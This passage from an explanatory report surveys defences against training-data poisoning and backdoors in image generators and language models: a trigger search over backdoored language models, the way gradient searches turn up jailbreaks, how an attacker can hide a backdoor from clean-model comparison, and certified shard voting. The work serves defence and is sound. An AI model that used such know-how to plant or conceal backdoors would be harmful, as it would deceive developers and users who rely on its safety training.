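How well this works depends on how common the logo is. Suppose a model checks 20 random pictures at a time and detects the logo only if at least two of them contain it. If 25% of the pictures have the logo, 98% of the batches will meet that threshold. At a poison rate of 5%, which was enough for Jang and colleagues' attacks with a trigger, 26% will, and at 1% fewer than 2% will. Sorting the pictures by subject first would help if the logo appeared on only one kind of object. Checking 3,000 pictures takes 150 batches, but checking LAION-Aesthetic's 600 million would take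 30 million.

Associative poisoning leaves no repeated object for a detector to find. Mohus and colleagues explain that most backdoor detectors look for a small group of odd samples or unusual activity inside the model, while their attack spreads a slight change over many ordinary pictures. They propose an audit that calculates the mutual information between every pair of labelled features and flags the pairs with the most extreme values. The developer then makes the flagged features independent by resampling the data, changing labels or running the attack in reverse.

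Mohus and colleagues didn't test the audit, and it can't distinguish a planted link from a true one. In a dataset of faces, it would probably flag the link between beards and being male. Making those two features independent would train the generator to draw beards on women as often as on men. The audit could also miss an attack that erases a true link, because the mutual information would be close to zero, as it is for any unrelated pair.

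Changing the labels won't repair a generator that trains on pictures alone. Resampling can't undo the attack in Mohus and colleagues' worked example, because the attack left no men without high cheekbones in the dataset, so the developer would need new pictures. Even in the clean version of that dataset, the developer would have to delete at least 18% of the data to remove the natural link between the two features.

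Mohus and colleagues suggest checking the flagged pairs against a small trusted dataset or asking an expert to review them. A doctor would know, for example, that pneumonia isn't nine times as common in men as in women. But neither check helps with features nobody has labelled.

For language models, Draganov and colleagues found in February 2026 that some poison survives defences applied to the training data.

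### Why routine tests catch some attacks and miss others

A routine evaluation gives the model many ordinary tasks and averages the scores. If an attack affects a share $s$ of the tasks and lowers the score on each of them by $d$, the average falls by

$$\Delta = s\,d$$

Broad degradation can be large enough that a developer could hardly miss it. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in Stable Diffusion XL, its alignment score on general prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24, below the 0.26 scored by an image model from 2017.

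Targeted manipulation keeps at least one of the two numbers close to zero. If no test prompt contains a backdoor's trigger, $s$ is zero. A logo can appear in response to any prompt, but $d$ is tiny because the logo barely changes the usual scores. In associative poisoning, each picture can be good on its own. A tester has to try the right inputs or measure the right property to find these attacks. For a backdoor, that usually means finding the trigger.

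### Searching a language model for its trigger

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether a defender could find a backdoor's trigger. They made about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors made a model answer harmful requests or label them as safe, and others made its answers negative. The defender had the model's weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data or clean version of the model.

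The simplest method added about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list and knew where in the prompt to place it. The test shows whether a trigger stands out once someone tries it, but a defender would first have to think of trying it. A single search takes about 3.6 million model responses. If the trigger could be any two tokens from the list, there would be 576 million combinations to try.

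Three more sophisticated methods used the model's gradients to search for text that caused the unwanted behaviour. None of them found the trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which get around a model's safety training without using the backdoor.

Ordinary tokens can also cause false alarms. In one test, the real trigger ranked only 345th. In another, 97% of the random tokens made the model label harmful requests as safe, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself, but weak safety training could also be the cause.

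To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers looked inside the models. They measured how strongly the input affects the link between the weights and a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. If $B$ is the strength of that behaviour inside the model, $\theta$ the weights and $x$ the input, the measure is the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, of the matrix

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}$$

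For each candidate $c$, they compared the value with and without it:

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{without } c)}$$

A low ratio suggests that the candidate bypasses the model's usual refusal mechanism. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or lower removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. But the study gives the cutoff as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another, and a defender who didn't know the trigger couldn't easily choose between them.

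Some backdoors respond to a subject instead of an exact phrase. One trained on names for a US politician also responded to other US politicians, up to 97% of the time. Such a backdoor is easier to find because a tester doesn't need to guess the exact name. But if the model becomes negative about only one person, a search through random tokens is unlikely to reveal it, so the defender has to suspect the right person first.

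### Comparing a model with a clean one

Comparing a poisoned model with a clean version of it makes some changes easier to see. Hughes and colleagues compared their backdoored models with clean ones trained on the same data without the poison. Average accuracy on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models'. But scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, differed by up to 10%. Backdoors that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests lowered the score, while those that made its answers negative raised it.

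Hughes and colleagues conclude that basic monitoring can reveal tampering. But the shift is visible only when the model is compared with a clean one, which they argue defenders rarely have. A company that trains its own models could use the previous version for this comparison, but every update changes some scores for harmless reasons.

An attacker who controls training can also make the comparison harder by penalising any change in the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, this worked for several backdoors that made answers negative but mostly failed for those that stopped the model from refusing requests. The penalty also cut the 8-billion-parameter models' general abilities roughly in half.

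Trying to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger can damage the model's other abilities. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of a network in the hope that the backdoor depends on only a few of them. Deleting half of the attention heads or half of another type of layer cut the success rate of anti-refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10% and 7%, respectively, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. When they pruned 90% of a model, backdoors that made answers negative became more effective, even though the model's knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

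### Guarantees for generated text

A detector may fail against an attack its designers never considered. Certification is more general because it proves that up to a certain number of poisoned examples can't change an answer, whatever those examples contain. Researchers first developed such guarantees for classifiers, and *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended them to text generators.

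Their method splits the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each. The models then vote on every token of the answer. A poisoned example belongs to only one shard, so it can corrupt at most one vote. If the winning token has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up has $V_2$, then $k$ poisoned examples can't change the result as long as

$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k+1$$

The factor of two is there because a corrupted model can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up.

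Ghitu and Wicker certify two properties. Stability means that poison can't change the answer at all. Validity means that poison can't make the model give a particular harmful answer, though it might change the wording.

Validity is often much easier to guarantee. Suppose 500 models split their votes among three harmless opening words, with 170, 165 and 165 votes. The leader is only five votes ahead, so three poisoned examples could change the opening. But to make a harmful word with no votes win, an attacker would have to corrupt 126 models. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm calculates this number by repeatedly moving votes from the most popular words to the harmful one until it wins.

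Each token in a longer answer depends on the tokens before it. The guarantee for a passage is therefore only as strong as that for its weakest token:

$$r_{1:L} = \min_{i\le L} r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the smallest number of poisoned examples that might change token $i$, and $L$ is the length of the passage. All the models also have to vote on one token before any of them can start on the next. Voting on whole phrases is faster but weakens the guarantee, because models that agree on the meaning may split their votes between different wordings.

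In the largest experiment, an assistant had to choose the right software tool for a request. The researchers split 50,000 training examples into 500 shards of 100, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each, and had the models vote. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the assistant choose a different valid tool. This number is close to the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments only by coincidence, since 500 voting models can guarantee at most about 250.

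With the guarantee, a response took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running all the models at once could cut this to 0.3 seconds, but would require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model made responses about six times faster, but it lowered the median guarantee to 163 examples and the assistant's accuracy from 67% to 54%. Without any fine-tuning, accuracy was 40%. A certified answer can still be wrong, because the guarantee only rules out changes caused by poison.

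Guarantees were weaker for preference data, where the researchers used only 20 shards. With nine poisoned examples, they could guarantee for only 26% to 55% of prompts, depending on the model, that the answer wouldn't start with the first token of a chosen harmful response. The figure rose to 93% to 99% when they calculated the guarantee for many prompts together, because an attacker has to spread the same poison over all of them. These higher figures don't apply to an attacker who targets only one prompt.

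Voting also helped against attacks too large for the guarantee to cover. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models insert a chosen name or topic, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model, but at most 5.7% of the time against the 20 voting models. Most of the shards probably contained poison, but the other models can easily outvote one that inserts the name or topic only some of the time.

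The certificates cover only post-training data. All 500 models in the tool experiment started from the same pre-trained model, so a backdoor planted there could affect every vote. Ghitu and Wicker also say their method doesn't by itself solve the problem of backdoors with triggers. The method wouldn't transfer easily to image generators either, because 500 models would generate 500 different pictures, with no majority.

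### Knowing where the data came from

A developer who knows where each item came from can keep out some poison without recognising it. Since Carlini and colleagues' study, several image datasets have adopted integrity checks that work this way. The publisher stores a digital fingerprint of each picture, and anyone who downloads the dataset later can discard pictures whose fingerprints no longer match. This stops an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces its pictures, but not one whose poison was already there when the publisher recorded the fingerprints. A Wikipedia snapshot that left out very recent edits would avoid most vandalism.

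Buying data from a known supplier, as Nightshade's creators want developers to do, removes the risk posed by anonymous uploads. But the supplier could be the attacker, or could have unknowingly collected poisoned data. A record of each picture's origin would not reveal associative poisoning by a supplier who used only genuine pictures.

Checking for planted links requires a trusted dataset, which may be hard to get. Mohus and colleagues call guaranteed clean datasets unrealistic. Comparing datasets from two independent suppliers could be a partial substitute, even if the developer fully trusts neither supplier. If two features are strongly linked in only one dataset, that link is worth investigating. The difference might have a harmless cause, but an attacker would have to poison both datasets in the same way to hide a planted link from this comparison.

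Good records also help a developer who has to restore a version of the model from before an attack. Shan and colleagues see few alternatives, because methods for making a model forget specific data don't work well at this scale. If the developer has saved the model after each of 16 updates and can test for the fault, they can find the update that introduced it in four tests by halving the range each time. They can then start searching for poison in the data added in that update.
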